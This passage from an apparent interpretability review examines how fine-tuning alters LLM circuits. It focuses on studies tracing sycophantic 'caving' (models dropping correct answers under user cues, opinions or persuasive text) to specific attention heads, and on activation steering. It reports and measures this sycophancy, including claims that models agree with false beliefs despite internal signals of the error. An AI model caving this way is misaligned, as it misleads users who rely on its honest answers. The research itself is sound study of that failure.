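They then ran edge attribution patching on the fine-tuned models, kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores in each layer. The scores were concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest total scores. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as weak but don't give a correlation coefficient. Attention changed much less in Llama-2-7B (average divergence between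 about 0 and 1) than in Llama 3.2 1B (between about 7 and 10).

The values for Llama 3.2 1B are surprisingly high. An average of 7 means that tuned heads typically give less than 1% of their weight to the positions the original heads attended to. That would be a remarkably large change after two or three passes through the training data, so the measurement needs checking before anyone relies on its absolute size.

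A similar question applies to the importance scores. In Llama-2-7B, which has as many layers and heads as Llama 3.1 8B, corrupting the 400 highest-scoring edges lowered performance by 79% to 84%, but corrupting 400 random edges also lowered it by 52% to 58%. It is hard to see why corrupting random edges would lower performance so much when 400 edges are only about one in 4,000 of the total.

Even if the measurements are right, change and importance might not match. A head may attend to the right place before fine-tuning and continue to do so afterwards. It may also keep its attention pattern but copy different information, which the KL divergence can't detect. Most importantly, Li and colleagues measured importance only in the fine-tuned model, where a layer can score highly because the task already depended on it before fine-tuning. To explain the change in behaviour, a researcher would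 need to measure how much each layer's importance changed.

Li and colleagues also found that when two tasks shared more of their important components, training on one tended to do more damage to the other. Freezing the shared components during training reduced the damage in all nine cases they report, by between 2% and 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. They don't compare this with freezing an equal number of random components. That comparison would be useful because, in *CircuitKIT*'s tests, training only the parameters selected by a circuit search was no better for the task than training a random selection of the same size. Both kinds of restricted training also did less damage to general text prediction than training every parameter.

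### Testing which updates matter

Perlman and colleagues did find a close match between changes in attention and their value for the task. They studied RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B that scores how relevant a document is to a search query. Its developers had trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

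For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W and a rank r of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Because the correction is separate from W, researchers can remove it from any part of the model. In their "keep" tests, Perlman and colleagues kept the attention corrections in only one head, layer or block of neighbouring layers. In their "omit" tests, they removed the corrections from that part alone. Removing a correction returns a head to its state before training, so the test measures the value of training the head rather than the value of the head itself.

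Each ranking received a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the relevant document was nearer the top. Training had raised the score on 50 queries from 0.199 to 0.911. Both kinds of test pointed to the middle of the network, around layers 10 to 18. Keeping the attention corrections only in blocks from this region raised the score by more than 0.4 over the base model, more than half of the full gain of 0.712.

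Much of that 0.4 may come from the feed-forward corrections rather than from attention. Every test kept the feed-forward corrections throughout the network, but the base model used for comparison had no corrections at all. Keeping the attention corrections of almost any single layer gave a similar gain, which also suggests that the feed-forward corrections contribute much of it. The omit tests don't have this problem, and the middle layers mattered most in those too.

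Perlman and colleagues then measured how much of each head's attention went to pairs of tokens that should matter for search. They left out attention to the first token, because many heads use it as a sink. Attention to rare words increased in layers 8 to 19, and attention from the document to the query increased in layers 8 to 22. Across blocks of six layers, the change in attention to rare words had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gain from keeping the corrections in that block. Neighbouring blocks share five of their six layers, so the 27 blocks provide far fewer than 27 independent data points. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational.

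These results don't necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the KL divergence counts any redirection of attention, including ones irrelevant to the task, while Perlman and colleagues counted attention to words that plausibly help with ranking. They also measured the importance of the updates, which is closer to what we need to explain changed behaviour. Their tests would be worth repeating on the caving behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B.

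### Why finding the same heads doesn't rule out new ones

A high overlap between the important heads in the base and fine-tuned models doesn't by itself show that training built nothing new. If researchers test the fine-tuned model using only a list of heads taken from the base model, they can't find any new ones. Pandere and colleagues avoided this mistake by ranking all the heads again after training, as did Gupta and Gupta. But they could still have missed new mechanisms that lie outside the attention heads or are made up of many small contributions.

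Suppose three heads contribute 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 to the logit difference that makes a base model cave. After fine-tuning, they contribute 2.2, 1.6 and 1.1, and 30 neurons that used to contribute nothing now add 0.1 each. The heads account for only 0.4 of the total increase of 3.4, and the neurons account for the other 3.0, or 88%. A study that ranked only heads would find the same three at the top before and after fine-tuning, so it would report strengthening and miss the neurons' new contribution.

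The measured overlaps are also incomplete, which allows for some new heads. When seven of the top eight heads are shared, one is different after training. In Pandere and colleagues' lists of the ten most important heads, one or two changed in each model. Even a head that appears on both lists may have learned to copy something new.

The keep and omit tests offer a better check. In the keep test, a researcher copies the fine-tuned weights of only the known heads into the base model and measures how much of the new behaviour appears. If most of it appears, a new circuit can explain little of the change. If little appears, the known heads may depend on changes in earlier layers, so the researcher should also run the omit test, which restores the known heads in the fine-tuned model to their base weights and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each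 set of key and value weights, so those weights can only be swapped for all four heads together.

Nuti and colleagues avoid choosing components in advance by splitting every layer of the fine-tuned model into two parts. If xₗ is the residual stream entering layer l of the fine-tuned model, the next residual stream is exactly

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f_before(xₗ) + [ f_after(xₗ) − f_before(xₗ) ]

The functions f_before and f_after are what the layer adds with its old and new weights. The expression in square brackets is the fine-tuning component. Both functions receive the same input, so the component is zero in any layer whose weights did not change, even if changes in earlier layers altered what that layer receives. To measure the overall contribution of fine-tuning on a prompt, they add up each part over all layers at the last token and compare the lengths of the two sums:

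TuCo = ‖fine-tuning sum‖ / ( ‖pretraining sum‖ + ‖fine-tuning sum‖ )

If the sums have lengths 1 and 9, TuCo is 0.1. Scaling the fine-tuning component also changed behaviour. For example, increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The split includes everything the new weights do, so the effect of any new circuit is included. But the split can't be used to identify a new circuit, because a strengthened head and a newly built one both contribute to the same component.

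Another option is to search the added weights. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this for fine-tuning that introduces a new behaviour, such as refusing requests. It scores the learned units on pairs of prompts, one with the element that triggers the behaviour and one without it, and then verifies the chosen units on separate prompts. This search can find new units but leaves out the existing heads that those units may depend on.

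Whether a map of the base model is still useful after training also depends on how much the circuit changes. Pandere and colleagues expect tools calibrated on base models to transfer directly to their assistant versions. That is reasonable for heads that keep their role, but a map made before training can't include components that training adds to the circuit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) instead tries to predict the later circuit by training the model briefly on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and extrapolating from the small change in its parameters. In a test with Mistral-7B on the "John and Mary" task, smaller trial updates gave circuits that overlapped more with the circuit of the fully fine-tuned model. A researcher could use such a prediction to decide where to look, but would still need to search the trained model.

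### Standards for explaining a change

Accurate circuits for a model before and after fine-tuning may still not explain why its behaviour changed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms in their position paper, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. An explanation of the fine-tuned model alone doesn't show which of its features existed before fine-tuning. Subtracting one explanation from the other shows what differs, but some differences may be unrelated to the behaviour change or may appear after any fine-tuning.

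They therefore define the change itself as the thing to explain. With B for a measure of behaviour and ε for a threshold chosen in advance, a behavioural shift has occurred if

| B(new model) − B(old model) | > ε

An explanation should draw on both models and on the training that turned one into the other. They propose ten standards for it:

| Standard | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | The same prompts, metric and settings for both models |
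| Localisation | Specific layers, heads or other parts where the change occurs |
| Contrastive relevance | Differences that go with the change in behaviour and are not there when behaviour stays stable |
| Robustness | The same result with paraphrased prompts and repeated training runs |
| Specificity | A placebo model, trained in the same way on data that should not cause the shift |
| Causal verifiability | Interventions that undo the shift or bring it about |
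| Operability | A way to reverse the shift with little other damage |
| Onset localisation | Intermediate checkpoints that reveal when the internal change first appeared |
| Traceability | A record of the data, prompts and settings behind each claim |
| Clarity and calibrated claims | Clear wording that separates correlation from causal evidence |

Most of these are familiar controls, but circuit studies often leave out the placebo. For the Tülu 3 comparison, the placebo could be a copy of the DPO checkpoint trained with as much reinforcement learning as the RLVR model, but with rewards unrelated to the task. A difference that appears in both the RLVR model and the placebo would be a poor explanation for any effect specific to RLVR's rewards.

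Ciaperoni and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice. On 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms, the share of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers that recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A control model trained on correct medical advice showed no significant change. For one prompt, an analysis of the fine-tuned model alone identified "headache" as the most influential word, but a comparison with the original model showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most.

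Copying activations from the old model into the new one at the third-to-last layer raised the new model's rate of urgent-care recommendations to 22.6%. The opposite patch lowered the old model's rate by 18.3 percentage points, and patching an early layer had no significant effect. This is causal evidence, but it gives little information about where the change began, because a patch so close to the output nearly replaces the answer itself.

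In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers identified layer 13 of 32 by measuring differences between the two models, after rescaling the dimensions so that a few very large ones did not dominate. Patching there made the new model's answers more like the old model's, and a language model judged them almost as safe. Layer 13 is a more informative location than one near the output, but the patch replaces everything in the residual stream at that layer, so it can't show whether fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit in the earlier layers or created a new one.

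A separate test on Llama 3.1 8B used only the models' written answers. The original model recommended urgent care 46.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% after training on bad medical advice and 48.4% for a placebo model trained on creative writing. Adding the clause "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt significantly raised the original model's rate but had no significant effect on either trained model. The researchers conclude that the loss of sensitivity to the clause was not specific to the medical training. The evidence for this is weak, because the placebo model may not have lost any sensitivity. The confidence interval for the clause's effect on its rate, from −4.3 to 12.9 percentage points, overlaps heavily with the original model's, from 2.2 to 17.2. The researchers would need to compare the clause's effect on those two models directly, with more prompts.

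## One circuit followed through training: giving up a correct answer

A model may drop a correct answer because the user wrote "I think the answer is B". To find out whether training creates this tendency or only strengthens an existing one, Gupta and colleagues followed the attention heads responsible for it from the Llama 3.1 8B base model through the checkpoints of Tülu 3. They know of no earlier study that followed such heads stage by stage. They repeated the main tests on OLMo 2, another model family with published checkpoints, and ran some of them on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models.

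### Four cues and a few shared heads

The questions came from four public multiple-choice tests. Each question had a plain version and a version with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as B on the planet question. There were four kinds of cue:

- The user suggests B as the answer.
- A fake earlier reply makes it look as if the model has already chosen B.
- The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about B.
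- The same question appears earlier in the prompt as an example, with B marked as correct.

Researchers usually treat these as four separate biases. All four led the assistant models to give up correct answers, on 4% to 98% of the questions they answered correctly without the cue.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues patched one head at a time at the last position, using its output on the plain prompt. They ranked the heads in a band of middle layers by how many switched answers each one reversed. They then patched the top heads together and tested them on other switches, pooled over the four kinds of cue:

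| Switches reversed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 heads | 92% | 85% | 69% | 44% |
| Top 16 heads | 94% | 96% | 88% | 58% |

In the three smaller models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the switches. In Llama, a fifth of the test switches were also used to select the heads, so 92% may be slightly too high. Ranking the heads on three kinds of cue and testing them on the fourth gives better evidence that the cues share a mechanism. Heads chosen this way reversed 81% to 98% of the switches in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect is spread over many more heads.

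### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues label the heads by which tokens they attend to from the last position. A reader is a head whose largest attention weight falls most often on the letter of the cued option. A writer is a head that reverses many switches when patched but usually attends most to other tokens. In Llama, the readers are head 19 of layer 16, head 28 of layer 18 and head 14 of layer 20. The writers are heads 8 and 11 of layer 15 and head 24 of layer 17.

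There is only weak evidence for the relay that the names suggest, in which readers pick up the cued letter and writers pass it on to the answer. Two of the Llama readers come after all three writers, so they can't pass the writers anything. Gupta and colleagues tested the path only in Gemma 2 2B. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when the writers kept their values from the cued run. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 switches, and 3 when the writers kept those values. The writers therefore pass on signals from other heads as well as from the readers.

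Whether a head is labelled a reader also depends partly on the answer the model is about to give, because the cued letter appears in the list of options as well as in the cue. On questions with no cue, the readers in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 attended most to a given wrong letter 22% to 47% of the time when the model then chose it, and 4% of the time when the model answered correctly. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat reader attention as descriptive and base their causal claims on interventions. In Llama, patching suggests that the writers are the heads that matter causally.

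### Heads that predate assistant training

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring the base model's weights in them should reduce an assistant model's caving. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the three readers and three writers into Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. In this and their other tests of caving in chat format, they measured caving as the share of a fixed set of cued prompts that the model answered with the cued option. Caving was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 100% before and 95% to 99% after.

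To check that copying weights can change caving, they also copied weights from the SFT checkpoint into the base model. Copying only the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers raised the base model's caving in chat format from 21% to 57%. Copying all of layers 0 to 11 raised it to 90%. All six readers and writers are in layers 15 to 20, so these copies changed the heads' inputs but not the heads themselves. This fits better with the hypothesis that training added a switch than with the hypothesis that it built a new circuit.

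The weight copies don't show that the base model already uses these heads to follow cues, but a test on five pairs of base and assistant models gives some evidence that it does. Gupta and colleagues replaced each attention layer's output at the last position, one layer at a time, with that layer's output on the plain prompt. The most effective layer accounted for 51% of caving in the base models and 54% in the assistants, and in Llama it was layer 17 in both. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only five pairs and the intervals for each were wide.

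Base models also often give up correct answers when the prompt is plain text. The next table shows the percentage of questions on which each model did so, counting only questions that both the base and assistant versions answered correctly without the cue.

| | Plain text, base | Plain text, assistant | Chat format, base | Chat format, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 58 | 0 | 48 |
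| Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 19 | 46 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33 | 43 | 19 | 77 |

Assistant training seems to have created caving in Llama in chat format, but it reduced caving from 75% to 58% in plain text. The chat comparison for Llama uses only 40 questions, because the base model rarely answers correctly in that format. OLMo 2 is the exception, because its caving increased after training in both formats. Its plain-text increase was no longer statistically significant when Gupta and colleagues measured caving from written answers instead of letter scores.

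### How caving appears in chat format

The Llama base model rarely caves in chat format, so some part of assistant training must cause the caving. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base model with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The tuned models caved on 86% to 94% of the cued prompts, depending on the training sample. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which was trained on about 939,000 prompts, caved on 80%.

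The eight heads found earlier in Meta's assistant also contributed to caving in the tuned models. Intervening on them reversed 54% to 73% of these models' switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Training on 200 coding examples had a similar effect on caving (81% to 91%), but intervening on the eight heads reversed only 37% to 58% of those switches. A model can therefore learn to cave in chat format from data that contain no examples of caving.

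Changing the prompt produced part of this effect without any training. Gupta and colleagues placed eight generic exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question. In a control condition, they wrote the same exchanges as plain question-and-answer pairs, without the markers for who is speaking. They tested 383 questions with cues, chosen without regard to any model's answers:

| | Correct without the cue | Rise in probability of the cued option | Caving on questions answered correctly |
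|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 | 77% of 183 |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 | 0% of 11 |
| Base, chat format, after eight chat turns | 25% | 0.14 | 46% of 97 |
| Base, chat format, after the same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 | 0% of 53 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT, chat format | 56% | 0.47 | 63% of 216 |

In a separate set of switches caused by the chat turns, patching the three readers and three writers together reversed 53% of the switches. Patching only the writers reversed 48%, and patching only the readers reversed 2%, which is further evidence that the Llama readers have little effect.

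Adding a single vector to the base model also reproduced the behaviour. At layer 12, Gupta and colleagues averaged the residual vector at the last position of uncued prompts in the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the same average for the base model. Adding the difference to the base model raised its caving rate from 18% to 87% on prompts they had not used to compute the vector, compared with 78% for the SFT checkpoint. Adding a random vector of similar length had no effect. The test is not fully independent, because 45 of its 120 prompts shared a question with the prompts used to compute the vector.

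All of these changes made the base model more likely to cave, but they also made it better at answering plain questions in chat format. They may have enabled multiple-choice answering in general, with cue-following as one part of it. The best evidence for a more specific effect comes from comparing chat turns with the same text without roles. On 41 prompts that the base model answered correctly after either prefix, it caved on 19 after the chat turns and on none after the text without roles. Those 41 prompts cover only 11 different questions, and Gupta and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. The difference was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, which caved on 7 of 42 prompts after the chat turns and on none after the text without roles.

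### From DPO to reinforcement learning

To see what the last stage of training adds, Gupta and colleagues compared each DPO checkpoint with the reinforcement-learning checkpoint trained from it. They measured susceptibility, the rise in the probability of the cued option, on questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the change in susceptibility between the two checkpoints, in percentage points:

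| | Milder suggested answers | The four kinds of cue | Two further kinds of cue | Arithmetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +7.5 | +5.0 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +7.4 | +5.3 | +3.6 | +11.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +1.5 | +0.9 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | +3.1 | +3.6 | – | – |

Susceptibility rose in all 12 of these tests, and 11 of the rises were significant after correcting for the number of tests. A thirteenth test, on Tülu 3 70B, found no change. Most of the rises were small, and they varied with the cue. In Tülu 3 8B, the effect of a wrong example grew by 13.2 points, while the effect of the standard suggested answer grew by 0.9, which is indistinguishable from no change. This may be because strong suggestions left little room for a rise. In a separate test, both checkpoints gave up the correct answer on at least 98% of questions under two of the three strongest wordings.

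Gupta and colleagues found no reliable change in confidence on the plain questions after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the models did not cave because they had become less sure of their answers. They also raised and lowered confidence directly, by adding a vector to the activations in 13 settings across four model families, but caving did not consistently increase or decrease.

The results show that susceptibility grew during the last stage, but not which part of that stage caused the increase. Tülu 3's checkable rewards don't favour agreement with the user. Each pipeline has only one training run. Neither has a placebo model, so any further training of that length might have produced the same rise. The overall recipe clearly matters too, since Meta's own assistant, built from the same base, was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the final Tülu 3 checkpoint.

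### Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether changes in attention could explain the rise. They recorded the attention patterns of the DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints on the same prompt. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's patterns in six middle layers, at every head and position, while it computed everything else with its own weights. The six layers were 10 to 15 in Tülu 3, directly below the lowest reader, and 12 to 17 in OLMo 2 7B.

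If S is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

M = ( S(swapped) − S(own) ) / ( S(donor) − S(own) )

where the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns. Suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the reinforcement-learning checkpoint 0.36. If the DPO checkpoint rises to 0.34 with the other's patterns, M is 0.04/0.06 = 0.67.

On held-out questions with suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions of the swap in Tülu 3, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo 2. The models still answered the plain questions correctly. In a related test on similar questions, the total difference between the checkpoints was about 6 percentage points in both pipelines, so the swap probably changes the cued option's probability by about 4 points.

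As a control, Gupta and colleagues swapped the patterns in other sets of layers. They had decided beforehand that the middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any set outside the middle band and the readers' layers. Tülu 3 failed this test because two random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer.

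They then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline, also leaving out the main writer's layer. Each set moved less than 30% in both directions. Swapping layer 17 alone in Tülu 3 moved 64% to 68%, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%. Independent effects would add up to well over 100%, so the middle layers probably act partly through the writer. Leaving out the writer's layer is reasonable, but the explanation came from looking at the failed result, and the new controls used the same questions. A replication on new questions would make the explanation much more secure.

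The swap shows that attention in the middle layers carries most of the difference, but not that training changed the weights there. The donor's attention in layer 10 depends on everything the donor computed in layers 0 to 9, so importing its patterns also imports the effects of changes in those earlier layers.

Importing only the donor's queries moved 46% to 50% of the difference in Tülu 3 and 54% to 57% in OLMo 2, more than importing only its keys. In Tülu 3, importing the donor's values while keeping the model's own attention patterns still moved 33% to 38% of the difference, so what the heads copy had also changed, which Gupta and colleagues had not expected.

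In another test, they strengthened or weakened attention to the cue until the reader heads' attention matched that in the other checkpoint. Doing this in the six middle layers moved 75% to 99% of the difference. Doing it only at the three reader heads moved none of it in Tülu 3 and just over a third in OLMo 2. The reader heads attend more to the cued letter after reinforcement learning, but this increase probably did not cause the change in Tülu 3, though it could be mistaken for the cause.

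Gupta and colleagues list 13 rules that they set in advance and that their results did not meet, including the control rule for Tülu 3. They recorded the rules in a project log without external timestamps, so readers have to trust the dates. The list still makes it much easier to see which claims needed a second attempt.

### Free-form answers and correct cues

The circuit matters much less when the model answers in its own words. When the user suggested a wrong answer to an open trivia question, patching the circuit's heads in Gemma 2 2B restored 15.6% of the switched answers, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama, it restored 4 of 56 switched answers, one more than the best random set of heads. Patching only the writers in Llama restored 10 of the 56.

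Reasoning before answering reduced caving more on arithmetic questions, where a model can redo the calculation, than on knowledge questions, where it usually can't derive a forgotten fact. When Tülu 3 8B reasoned first instead of answering immediately, its caving rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic questions and from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

Weakening attention to the cue reduces caving, but it also removes much of the benefit of correct suggestions. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on the cue by 0.1, then rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. This removed 75% of the caving that incorrect suggestions had added, and 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%. The method also requires knowing which part of the prompt is the cue.

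### Persuasion and the same head in layer 17

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found the same Llama head from a different starting point. They gave models 489 factual questions, each with nine passages that used logic, authority or emotion to argue for a wrong answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave up its correct answer in 47% of cases, although it was instructed to put accuracy above agreement with the user.

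They patched each head with its output from a run without the persuasive passage. Head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points, and the next best head raised it by 12. Gupta and colleagues also found that this head was the main writer in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 2 7B, both studies found that head 19 of layer 18 was the strongest. The patching test on Llama used only 277 question-passage pairs, selected because the passage had clearly switched the answer, so its results describe cases where persuasion succeeded.

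Sun and colleagues call these decision heads and argue that they copy an option without judging it. From the last position, head 24 attends to one of the four options and writes a vector that identifies it. Its attention depends largely on a single feature at each option's tokens. With r for the residual vector at the last position, x for the vector at an option, and u and w for two learned directions, the attention score is approximately

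score ≈ (u · r) × c × (w · x)

where c is a positive constant. The first two factors are the same for all four options, so the option with the largest value of w · x gets the most attention. Raising this value artificially for one option made the models choose that option more often.

To find out what sets the feature, Sun and colleagues replaced keywords in the persuasive passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, with anonymous substitutes. They found that earlier attention layers changed the feature at the options when the keywords were present. Changing those earlier layers had much less effect on the answer when the decision heads' attention was held fixed. Together, these experiments link the words of the passage to the chosen letter, with an intervention at each main step.

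Two papers seem to disagree about what head 24 attends to. Sun and colleagues find that it attends to the option it copies, while Gupta and colleagues classify it as a writer because its strongest attention usually falls on something other than the cued letter. They may only be measuring attention differently. Sun and colleagues count all the tokens of an option and read the routing feature at the line break that ends it. A head that attends to that line break is attending to the option, but it doesn't count as a reader if only attention to the letter is measured.

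### Separating the opinion from the answer

A head that reverses caving may carry the user's opinion, or it may carry whatever answer the model has settled on. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, designed a control to separate these roles. They took science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. For the control, they removed the opinion and swapped two option labels so that the correct text was next to the letter B. The model's answer changes to B in both versions, but only the original version contains an opinion.

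They then copied the residual vector at the last position from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect before layer 17 in the run with swapped labels, but it began to restore the original answer around layer 12 in the run with a stated opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model selects an answer.

The heads divide in the same way. From layer 17 onwards, heads that mattered for the opinion also mattered for the swapped labels (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably select answers in general. Before layer 17, some heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these heads reduced caving from 100% to 13.5%. It took ten heads to reduce caving to 18.6% in Mistral 7B and 23.0% in Gemma 2 9B.

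Gupta and colleagues did not use this control, and their writer heads probably include both kinds. Two of the writer heads in Llama are in layer 15, where opinion heads occur, and head 24 is in layer 17, where answer selection begins. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of their heads may select answer letters in general. This would help explain why the four cues share heads, since any cue that changes the answer must eventually affect answer selection.

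Chen and colleagues found that 8 of the 10 strongest opinion heads were the same for trivia questions without options, but Gupta and colleagues could restore few such free-form answers in Llama. Both findings can be true, because the overlap shows that the same early heads rank highest, but not how much of the free-form caving they account for.

They also differ on whether removing a single head matters. Chen and colleagues set one opinion head's output to zero and raised Llama's accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues instead replaced the best single head's output with its average. In four of the five models they tested this way, this reduced caving by at most 1 point more than replacing a random head's output did. Chen and colleagues used only questions where the opinion had already changed the answer, which makes large effects more likely. Setting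 a value to zero can also do more than remove its signal, as Ahmad and colleagues showed for neurons.

Chen and colleagues compared the base Llama 3.1 8B with its assistant version. The two models shared seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten answer-selection heads. The answer-selection heads had almost identical effects in both models, but the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. They conclude that post-training amplified the heads that carry an opinion.

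This result and the plain-text result, in which Llama's assistant version caved less often than its base, can both be true. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the change in the answer each head accounts for on questions where both models caved, so those heads can account for more of each switch even as switches become rarer. The size of the increase is uncertain because choosing the ten strongest heads in the assistant favours the assistant in the comparison, and because the assistant saw a chat prompt while the base model saw plain text. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the assistant.

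### The proposed link with lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asks whether a model that agrees with a false statement has failed to notice the error. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed when the user stated a wrong answer rather than a right one. Pandey also ranked them by how much their output differed between true and false statements with no user involved. "Lying" here means only a signal inside the model that separates true from false assertions, and implies nothing about intent.

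In Llama 3.1 8B, 21 of the 32 highest-ranked heads appeared in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%. In Gemma 2 2B, setting the shared heads to zero raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

The four studies measured different things, even where they used nearly the same model:

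| | Influence on the model | Llama version | Heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Four kinds of cue | 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 | Patching reverses 92% of switches |
| Chen and colleagues | A stated opinion | 3.1 8B Instruct | 4 | Patching cuts caving from 100% to 13.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | A persuasive passage | 3 8B Instruct | 1 | Patching adds 47 points to the correct answer |
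| Pandey | A stated belief | 3.1 8B | 32 | 21 also rank highly for true and false statements |

Removing the opinion heads makes a model agree less, while removing Pandey's shared heads makes it agree more. This is the main reason to think that Pandey found a different mechanism. The shared heads seem to help the model resist a false claim. Chen and colleagues argue that because Pandey contrasts wrong opinions with right ones, the method finds heads that respond to truth and could miss heads that carry any opinion, true or false.

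The results are good evidence that information about the error is present when a model agrees with a false belief, but the claim that the model knows it is wrong goes beyond that evidence. Preserved accuracy is also less informative in some models than in others. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy was 50% both before and after the heads were set to zero, the same as guessing on true-or-false questions.

### When only the prompt changes

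Cues, opinions and persuasive passages all change the model's answer without changing its weights. Sun and colleagues measured how this happens most directly. In Llama 3 8B, they restored only the attention pattern of head 24 and left its value vectors as they were in the persuasive run. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, 89% of the gain from restoring the head's whole output. The persuasive passage had mostly changed which tokens the head attended to, and the correct option was still available to copy.

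This account depends on the options being in the prompt. When a model answers an open question, the prompt may contain no token of the correct answer for a head to attend to, so redirected attention can't work in quite the same way. That may be one reason the multiple-choice circuit explains so little of free-form caving.

The route can also depend on the order of the text. Sun and colleagues placed the persuasive passage before the options, so the options' tokens could take in information from it. In the comparison between base and assistant models, Chen and colleagues placed the opinion after the options, so its influence had to enter later in the prompt. Both accounts of where the influence enters may be right for their own prompts.

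When the user objected without suggesting another answer, writing only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that just 4 of Llama's 10 strongest early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that heads linked to this kind of retreat attend to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apologetic phrases. Gupta and colleagues provide causal evidence that attention to this part of the conversation matters. When they blocked attention to the user's challenge and the reply after it in layers 10 to 15 of Llama, retractions fell from 37% to zero, while blocking it in random layers had almost no effect. They also reversed 44% of the retractions in Llama and 75% in Gemma 2 2B by patching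 their readers and writers.

Prompts and training can also act on the same heads. Eight chat turns in the prompt and training on 200 examples each made the Llama base model give up correct answers, and patching largely the same heads could reverse the effect in both cases. A base model tested in plain text and an assistant tested in chat format differ in both prompt and weights, so a researcher has to vary these one at a time before attributing a difference in behaviour to training.

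## Explaining a change by a direction instead of a circuit

Gupta and colleagues made the Llama 3.1 8B base model give in to pressure like a trained assistant by adding a single vector to its activations. This explains the change by a direction, meaning a vector in activation space whose strength correlates with a behaviour. Directions are usually easier to find than circuits, and they suit traits such as flattery or malice, which appear across a whole reply rather than in a single answer token.

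### Measuring, adding and removing a direction

To find a direction, researchers record the residual stream at one layer on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, then subtract the averages:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋,  v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The strength of the direction in an activation h is its projection, p = h · v̂. Researchers can add the direction at a chosen strength α, which they call steering, or remove it:

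adding: h′ = h + α v̂

removing: h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with averages of (4, 1) when the trait is present and (1, 5) when it is absent. Then v is (3, −4) and v̂ is (0.6, −0.8). An activation of (5, 1) has a projection of 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. Adding the direction at strength 2 raises this to 4.2, and removing it lowers it to 0. The two averages project to 1.6 and −3.4, so 0 is not neutral, and an activation with the direction removed is still closer to the average for texts that show the trait. Zero ablation of neurons has the same problem.

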